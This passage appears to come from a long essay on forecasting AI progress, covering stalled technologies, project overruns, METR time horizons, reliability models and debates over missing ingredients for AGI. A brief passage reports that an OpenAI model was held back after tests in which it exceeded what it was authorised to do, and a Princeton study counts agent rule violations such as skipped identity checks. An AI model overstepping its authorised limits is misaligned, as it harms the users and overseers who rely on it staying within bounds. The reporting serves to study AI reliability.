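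Protein structure prediction changed almost as abruptly. Every two years since 1994, researchers have competed in a contest called CASP to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A score of about 90 out of 100 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, the best teams still scored around 40 in 2016, after a decade of little progress. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020. Predicting how proteins move and bind to one another remained harder, so whether this case counts as a success also depends on which predictions the goal includes.

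Go and protein structure prediction didn't have the problems that slowed the airport and the cars. A lost game or a wrong prediction does almost no harm, the score is clear, and the program does not have to work with fans, doors or other drivers. DeepMind also had plenty of examples, with about 170,000 known protein structures and as many games of Go as AlphaGo could play against itself. Both fields still needed a new method, and anyone judging protein structure prediction during the decade when CASP results barely improved would have said it had stalled.

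Memorable failed forecasts also get repeated more than sober ones, and not always accurately. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found several plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

The sample is also biased in the opposite direction. A last-stage stall can be permanent, but none of these six fields has stopped for good, perhaps because people mostly write histories of technologies that came into use. Individual companies did worse than their fields; Uber and General Motors, for example, both gave up their self-driving projects.

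### Speech recognition

In the 2000s, progress in speech recognition seemed to have stopped permanently. Researchers have long tested it on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, by measuring the share of words a program gets wrong. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives the results up to 2015, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) gives the 2017 figure.

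| Year | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% |
| 2000 | 19.3% |
| 2004 | 15.2% |
| 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2017 | 5.5% |

The IBM paper uses an estimate that people get about 4% wrong. The error rate fell by 55% in the five years to 2000 and by only 21% in the next four, though the evaluations differed somewhat from year to year.

In *Rest in Peas*, an essay on the "unrecognized death" of speech recognition, Fortner (2010) wrote that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001, at about 80%, and that adding data or computing power made no difference. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. Programs did well on narrow tasks, such as recognising spoken digits, but Fortner thought the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end. Leading researchers had proposed studying how the brain processes language instead. Fortner took this to mean that computers would need artificial intelligence before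 they could recognise speech, whereas Alan Turing and others had hoped that speech would be a step towards artificial intelligence.

Specialists objected to Fortner's essay. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. But O'Brien wrote in *It isn't perfect but give voice recognition a fair hearing* that nobody seemed to dispute Fortner's basic point that computers still could not understand free-form speech as people spoke it.

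Fortner overstated the plateau, since IBM's system reduced the error rate to 15.2% in 2004. He also wrote that official testing of conversational speech ended in 2002, but IBM achieved its 2004 result in a DARPA evaluation. Funding and testing did dwindle during the decade, so the error rate looks flat partly because fewer people were trying to reduce it or measuring it.

Within about a year of the essay, researchers reported large gains from deep neural networks. By 2015, several groups had reached error rates of 12% to 14% with much simpler systems than the best of 2004, and IBM had reached 8.0% by combining several kinds of network. Fortner was probably right that the older statistical models would not have reached human accuracy, but he took the failure of one method as evidence about every method that did not begin with an understanding of language. The new networks still learned from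 recordings and text, and their designers did not first have to work out how people understand speech.

Lim and colleagues measured human listeners themselves and found that their system's 5.5% error rate was still worse than the human rate. Telephone conversations were also only one test. *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) cites a Microsoft error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, and 40.9% for a research system that transcribed meetings through a single distant microphone. The meeting rate was almost as high as the rate for telephone speech had been in 1995.

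### How often projects finish late

Base rates can correct for the bias in a sample of famous stalls if they include forgotten projects. The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford. In a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, he and Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the expected benefits. More than four fifths of the on-budget projects were therefore late. Flyvbjerg's database covers over 16,000 projects, including Olympic Games and nuclear power plants, from more than 20 fields and 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

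An older figure, that one megaproject in a thousand succeeds, has a weaker basis. In an article for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg calculated it by multiplying three estimates: roughly one in ten megaprojects is on budget, one in ten is on time, and one in ten is as useful as promised. Multiplying them is correct only if the three outcomes are independent, but projects that run late usually overspend too.

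*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information-technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate, because a few projects went far over budget. The worst overrun was on a small project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

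For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law. By their formula, the chance that such a project ends up costing more than *x* times the estimate is

(*x*/2)^(−1.3).

A project that has reached double its estimate therefore has a 41% chance of reaching four times the estimate, and a project at four times has the same chance of reaching eight. Past overruns don't show that a project is close to finishing. Schedule overruns also followed a power law in the smaller set of projects with schedule data, which fits what happened to Berlin's opening dates.

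Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these extremes arise because a fault in one component spreads to others that depend on it, and they reproduced the effect in a computer simulation. That would also explain why integration causes so much trouble. Actual outcomes are probably worse than those in their data, because organisations rarely keep final figures for cancelled projects. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to take part, and those may have been the better-run ones.

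Energy technologies are closer to the cases here, since they have to be invented as well as built. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, timed 13 technologies, some of them consumer products, from the first laboratory test to wide use. They defined wide use as 20% of the highest level the technology ever reached, or of its current level if it was still growing. The median was 32 years, and times ranged from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. Ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years. The median time from laboratory test to first sale was 18 years, as was the median time from first sale to wide use, so a technology that has just reached the market is typically about halfway to wide use.

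Gross and colleagues deliberately included only technologies that succeeded, so their 13 cases show how long success takes but not how likely it is. *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), includes technologies that have got nowhere. The IEA tracks 640 technologies. About 40% of those not yet on the market have moved up at least one stage of development since 2020, compared with only 20% of those that were already commercially available in 2020. About 115 are on sale but hardly used, and almost 80 of these have been available for more than five years.

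The last stage is often the slowest for energy technologies, but the IEA attributes this mostly to weak demand, high prices and regulation. A heat-storage system that works well but finds no buyers has a different problem from a laser that doesn't ignite its fuel.

None of these studies gives the base rate for last-stage stalls. To calculate it, someone would have to record each project when informed people considered it nearly complete, and then follow all of them. The existing figures do suggest that delay is normal for big projects and that a few delays are extreme.

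### When an analogy carries weight

Without a base rate, people argue from particular cases. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book by the philosopher Paul Bartha, Easwaran points out that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones. People use them mainly when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for anything better.

The strength of an analogy depends on more than the number of similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785, when Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill thought this argument was weak because people knew so little about the other properties of planets that might matter to life.

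Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, argued in 1966 that the connections within each case matter as well as the similarities between them. She set three conditions for a good analogy. The two cases must share observable features. In the known case, those features must be causally connected to the outcome one wants to predict. And the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that causal connection.

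Bartha's 2010 version has two tests. The first is to state exactly how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the known case. The second is to give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His prediction was right, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth. Bartha's test allows for such cases, because the connection can be a strong correlation or even a mathematical proof. But Franklin used his analogy to argue for an experiment, and an analogy needs less support to show that an idea deserves testing than to show that it is probably true.

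The EUV source and NIF were similar in ways that did not predict how each would progress. Both fire powerful lasers at tiny targets to make a plasma, and in 2012 both were at least ten times short of their goals. NIF barely improved for years, then jumped when its fuel crossed a threshold. Tin plasma has no similar threshold, and the EUV source improved fairly steadily.

Projects as different as genome sequencing and machine translation can also stall for the same reason. A short read from a repeated stretch of DNA fits in many places, and "pen" fits two French words. In both cases, more evidence of the same kind doesn't settle the question. But the remedy for sequencing doesn't carry over to translation. A longer read could reveal the order of the repeats because that order was in the DNA molecule itself, whereas a longer story about Little John might never mention how big a playpen is.

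The six cases mostly stalled for different reasons, so together they are weaker evidence that the next project will stall than six cases with the same cause would be. Any one of them is a reason to expect a delay only if the new project shows signs of the same cause. Ruling out one cause isn't enough to show that a project won't stall, since Berlin's airport needed no scientific advance and still stalled.

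## How reliable AI systems are, and how fast that improves

If AI systems develop as self-driving cars did, they will look nearly finished long before anyone can trust them with important work. Researchers have tried to measure, mostly on software tasks, how often AI systems fail and how quickly that is changing. They know a fair amount about tasks that AI completes half the time, but very little about those it almost never gets wrong.

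### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled programmers to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line, attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. Agents do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50% success. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as

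*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

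The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. METR (2026) has tried to correct the common misreading that it is the length of time an AI system can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The programmers whose times set the task lengths are also new to each task, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but somebody who knew the project might need much less.

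The horizon shrinks a great deal when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 to 4 h | at least 4 |

The first two rows come from METR's original set of tasks, and the last comes from a larger set it introduced in January 2026. Readings of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon range from 3 hours 6 minutes to 4 hours, the figure the writer Ramez Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

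In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Opus 4.5 later seemed to gain capability without gaining reliability. Its 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A few months later, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was seven to nine times as long as Opus 4.5's, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

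METR can no longer measure the best models well. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate its time horizon, and it is running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In February 2026, METR (2026) described even its larger set of tasks as nearly saturated. In October, the latest model on its chart was still Mythos Preview, which it had added in May.

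In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus points out that METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough only at the 50% success level. The same tasks would leave plenty of room to improve if METR required 80% or 95% success. He is right, but METR has a good reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result, because even a perfect agent scores only 99% if one task in a hundred is broken.

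An AI system that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent. Retrying is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate would suggest. But a system that always fails at the same tasks is easier to work with than one that fails at random, as long as its users know which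 tasks those are.

### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to extrapolate from the 50% horizon to the higher success rates that METR can't measure. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would take. One would expect this if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any of them ruined the whole task. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks.

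Call the 50% horizon *T*. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*). Setting this equal to the required success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

The table gives the formula's results for a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last column shows how long the horizon at each success rate would take to reach 16 hours if all horizons double every four months.

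| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task | Doublings to reach 16 h | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 h | 0 | none |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 h 9 min | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2 h 26 min | 2.7 | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 min | 6.1 | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 83 seconds | 9.4 | 3 years 2 months |

Past 99% reliability, each additional nine cuts the length of task an AI system can complete at that reliability by a factor of ten. Regaining that length takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if task length doubles every four months. Ord assumed a doubling every seven months, so he estimated about two years per nine. At either rate, each nine takes as long as the last, as in Karpathy's "march of nines".

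The wait would be shorter if AI development sped up further. In November 2026, METR estimated from a review of Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

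### Problems with the model

As the required success rate rises, measured horizons shrink faster than Ord's formula predicts. The difference is small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a measured one of 15. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. For Mythos Preview, it predicts at least five hours, but the measured horizon was three or four.

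Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for the lifetimes of machines and patients. The chance of completing a task of length *t* becomes

exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ).

This is the same as Ord's model when κ is 1. If κ is lower, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the beginning will probably get through the rest. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. Larger AI models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no lower.

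A lower κ raises the success rate on very long tasks but reduces it on short ones. With κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69. Each further nine of reliability then takes 5.5 doublings of the horizon, or 22 months instead of 13.

These results persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he wrote that 99% horizons were probably shorter than his model had implied. But he had no replacement he trusted, and he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton's curve fitted seven models better and METR's fitted another seven better, but at 99% success Hamilton's curve gave horizons only a twentieth as long as METR's.

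Estimates of the 99% horizon are very uncertain. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. A curve of METR's type that passes exactly through both points puts its 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, and one of Hamilton's type puts it at 2.5 seconds, whereas Ord's original formula gives 4 minutes. None of these figures should be treated as a measurement. Opus 4.5 can clearly do some tasks with near-perfect reliability that take a person several minutes, but it fails at others that take a few seconds, and the curves average over both kinds.

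This averaging may also explain why the failure rate seemed to fall during a task. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each of two equally large groups of tasks, hard ones with a half-life of 10 minutes and easy ones with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent would fail 53% of 100-minute tasks, but doubling their length to 200 minutes would reduce the number of successes by only 7%, because it would already have failed nearly all the hard tasks. In the combined results, its failure rate would therefore seem to fall as a task went on.

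Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't rule it out, and uses repeated attempts at the same task to learn more. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and Ord's model held, succeeding at a task four times in a row would be as hard as completing one task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for AI than others that take people the same time.

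Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For five of the best models in METR's older data, his results suggest that they rise, but the results rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the newer data, the results depend on how METR obtained the human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

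Zhao's correction matters little to someone who gives an AI system varied work, because the combined curve already describes how often the system will fail. It matters more to a company that automates one job and runs it every day. If the job is one of the easy ones, the system could reach several nines of reliability on it even if its average 99% horizon is only seconds.

Another weakness of the months per nine is that they are calculated as if all doublings were equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For tasks longer than METR's, difficulty may also rise slowly over some ranges of length and quickly over others.

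### Measuring reliability separately

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) argue that success rates leave out much of what engineers mean by reliability. They borrow four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and ask whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), knows when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and avoids serious harm when it fails (safety).

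They turned these properties into twelve measures and tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The agents worked through 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench, in which they could issue refunds and change bookings. They dropped 24 of the original 50 airline cases because those contained errors.

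Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, renamed and rearranged the data that the agents' tools returned, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model checked for violations such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the customer-service cases and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models broke the rules less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when someone reworded a request. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

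A flat score in that last result does not mean that agents fail as often as they used to, because an agent that always fails a task gets the same consistency score as one that always succeeds. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it 80% of the time therefore drops from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer it. The researchers designed the score this way to keep reliability separate from capability, which is reasonable.

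Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks are a narrow sample and that they tried only one software setup on each. Their results still suggest that developers have improved some kinds of reliability, apparently the ones they worked on, and that greater capability did not automatically improve the others.

The researchers left safety out of their overall score so that a good average could not hide a rare disaster. OpenAI faced a similar problem with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI didn't hold it back for lack of skill. A skilled agent that oversteps its limits can do more damage than a weak one, so the failure rate people will accept falls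 as capability rises.

### Saturated benchmarks and whole jobs

AI systems can now go from failing almost all of a benchmark to nearly solving it in about a year. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best score rose from the low single digits in spring 2025 to about 85% by February 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, where the best score six months earlier was about 0.5%.

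AI agents have progressed more slowly on whole jobs. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. People judge whether a client would accept the result. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Project length alone could explain why this result is so far from the benchmark results. Half of the projects had taken the freelancers more than about 11.5 hours, which is five times GPT-5's 50% horizon. By Ord's original formula, a system like GPT-5 would complete about 3% of projects of that length. The match with the observed rate is partly luck, since METR's tasks are software and many of the freelance projects involve images or sound. Newer models can be used to test the formula, which implies that an agent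 with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 61% of 11.5-hour projects. If such an agent does far worse, something other than length is holding it back.

There are signs that METR's benchmark overstates the length of tasks AI can reliably complete in real work. Naam compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is Naam's own estimate, which allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

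Part of the gap between the OpenAI and METR figures comes from whose speed is used to measure a task's length. An expert can be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed, so a task that counts as 16 minutes inside OpenAI might count as more than two hours at METR. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted, which is harder to explain this way.

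METR's tasks differ from real work in that a computer can score them, they don't involve other people, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Models that do well on these tasks also do well at a great deal of paid programming, so *Against the METR graph*, by the critic Nathan Witkin, goes too far in claiming that the tasks are so contrived that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. But METR itself found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, and code that passes its tests can still need rework that the tests don't detect.

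Research is an especially demanding kind of whole job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people at OpenAI had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents eventually completed. Those tasks still count as successes, and the agents may have saved a lot of time on them.

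METR has tried to measure this kind of work with a metric that goes beyond pass or fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% cut cost them about $2,500 in labour.

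Each AI model could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and one contest is limited evidence. Still, the newer models made small but real improvements to a program that experts had been working on for two years.

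### What a percentage of AGI counts

Greg Brockman of OpenAI has estimated that the field is 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. He is well placed to judge, but the estimate isn't tied to a defined measure of progress, so nobody can check it or use it to work out how long the rest will take.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides the mind of a well-educated adult into ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and vision, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The two models came out 29 months apart, so at the same pace a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

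That forecast depends on the missing points being as easy to gain as the earlier ones. The same assumption was wrong when people extrapolated progress on the human genome from its first 1%. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so the rise from 27% to 57% is no guide to how fast that ability will come. Hassabis also lists this ability as a gap. The researchers warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and a person with severe amnesia can't do most jobs. As with the safety systems in Berlin's terminal, completing most of the parts doesn't provide most of the benefit.

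Even with an agreed unit, the percentage depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Suppose the goal is a system that can complete a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. On a linear scale, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is 0.8% of the way there. But horizons grow by doubling, and the system has made 16 of the about 23 doublings between one second and 2,000 hours. On a logarithmic scale, it is therefore 69% of the way there, close to Brockman's figure. The other seven doublings would take a little over two years at four months each.

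Both figures apply only if failing half the time is acceptable. If the system has to succeed 99% of the time, its horizon falls to 14 minutes under Ord's original formula. At that horizon, it has covered 43% of the doublings and about 0.01% of the length.

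## Whether the analogies carry over to AI

Measurements of AI's progress so far don't show whether it will meet one of the obstacles that stopped earlier projects. People who expect a stall think it will, but they disagree about which one.

### Rare cases and costly errors

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, basing the estimate on intuition. He had seen how AI predictions turned out over about 15 years, and he considered the remaining problems difficult but solvable. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said. His standard was an AI system that a manager would use in place of an employee or an intern. Many of his intuitions came from his five years of work on self-driving cars, so the estimate depends a good deal on whether office work is like driving.

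The usual objection to comparing AI with self-driving cars is that a car's mistakes can kill people. Karpathy sees the same problem in serious software, where one security flaw can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. AI agents also work so quickly that a low error rate can still produce frequent errors. Patel put the human driver's rate at about one mistake every seven years. If an agent made one serious mistake for every seven years of human work, a company running 1,000 copies of it would have one about every two and a half days, even at human speed.

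But most errors do little harm if somebody catches them in time, so the value of an unreliable AI depends heavily on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a person charges $50 for a task. An AI attempt costs $1, a person can check the result for $10, and if the result is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. If the AI succeeds half the time, the average cost is $1 + $10 + $25 = $36, which saves 28%. Using it saves money as long as it succeeds more than 22% of the time. AI can therefore earn money in many jobs long before it is reliable. But a self-driving car with a safety driver saves no labour even at 99.9% reliability, because watching the road takes as long as driving.

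But the march of nines also applies to checking. Suppose the same agent is right half the time, and the check passes every correct result but also passes 10% of the wrong ones. Then 91% of the results that pass are correct. Raising that to 99% requires a check that passes only 1% of the wrong results, and many fields have no check that good.

Mathematicians do have a good way to check their work. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for so large a claim, but the method still shows why a good check is useful. Failed attempts at such a proof use only computing time, whereas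 a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a strategy was sound.

Patel raised three more differences between cars and office work. He said that today's models already have much of the common sense that car developers had to build, so moving AI into a new occupation might be like taking Waymo to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure he agreed, because the models still have many gaps. But he accepted that a car has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car.

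Driving is thus a good guide to jobs in which errors do serious harm and are hard to catch, but not to jobs in which somebody can easily check the work. General capability requires doing both, so AI could take over a large part of the economy and still fall short of AGI for years because it can't do the first kind of job well enough.

### A missing ingredient

Other sceptics think that the current approach will never reach general capability, however many errors developers remove. Around 2020 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compared deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel, and engineers kept improving them, but reaching the moon takes rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks thinks that, in the same way, a hundred years of improvements to the basic architecture of current AI would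 not produce human-level intelligence.

He adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have worked out whether such rockets would reach the moon, and he thinks we know as little about human-level AI.

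Brooks's aeroplane analogy explains his view well but adds little evidence for it. An aeroplane can't reach the moon because its wings and engines need air, but Brooks doesn't identify anything that intelligence requires and deep learning cannot supply. He says he held the belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it. A reader of his blog also pointed out that the space between the Earth and the moon is empty, whereas many useful abilities lie between today's AI and a human mind, and developers can learn from each.

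Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks an age of research has now returned. But the article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

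Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI predicts well within existing theories but is not set up to replace them. James Clerk Maxwell reduced many separate laws about electricity and magnetism to four equations, which implied waves that nobody had yet detected and eventually led to radio. A system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly without leading to radio. This may be right, but most people never replace a scientific theory either, so an AI system could match nearly all human work without doing so.

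A more serious candidate for the missing ingredient is continual learning, the ability to retain what one learns on the job. Current models do learn within a task. Karpathy compares the text that a model is working on to working memory, and its training data to something a person read a year ago and half remembers. Patel estimated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 retained about 0.07 bits from each token, or fragment of a word, in its training data. While working, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much, but that record does not become part of the model when the task ends. An employee with six months' experience in a job is much more useful than a new one, and a model gains nothing comparable unless somebody retrains it or gives it good notes.

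AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, called learning on the fly an open research problem in 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 was new. People disagree about why it remains open. In a discussion on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, one reader gave an economic explanation. He or she argued that developers prefer to train a new model every few months because a model that kept learning would need a separate copy for each customer, who would have to start again with every new release. Another thought the obstacle was efficiency, because a system that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of five or ten, and nobody could work with it.

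If the obstacle is economic, developers will probably add continual learning soon after ordinary retraining stops paying off. But if efficiency is the obstacle, someone has to make a discovery first, and the case is closer to that of the human genome, which couldn't be completed until long-read sequencing was available. Patel said he had no idea whether to expect 5, 10 or 50 years.

Critics have often been wrong about what AI needs, as Fortner was about speech recognition. But OpenAI's Universe project, which Karpathy worked on around 2016, really was missing an ingredient. The project's goal was to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys more or less at random, so they rarely earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. They lacked the knowledge that a model gains by learning to predict text. Developers found a way to supply it in less than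 a decade, and now build such agents on top of language models.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even people who think AGI needs a new method should not assume it is far off. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for situations in which one knows nothing except how long something has already lasted. If it has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *s* years is

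*t* / (*t* + *s*).

One rule estimates the wait for the next advance from the time since the last comparable one. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after about five years if deep learning is dated to 2010.

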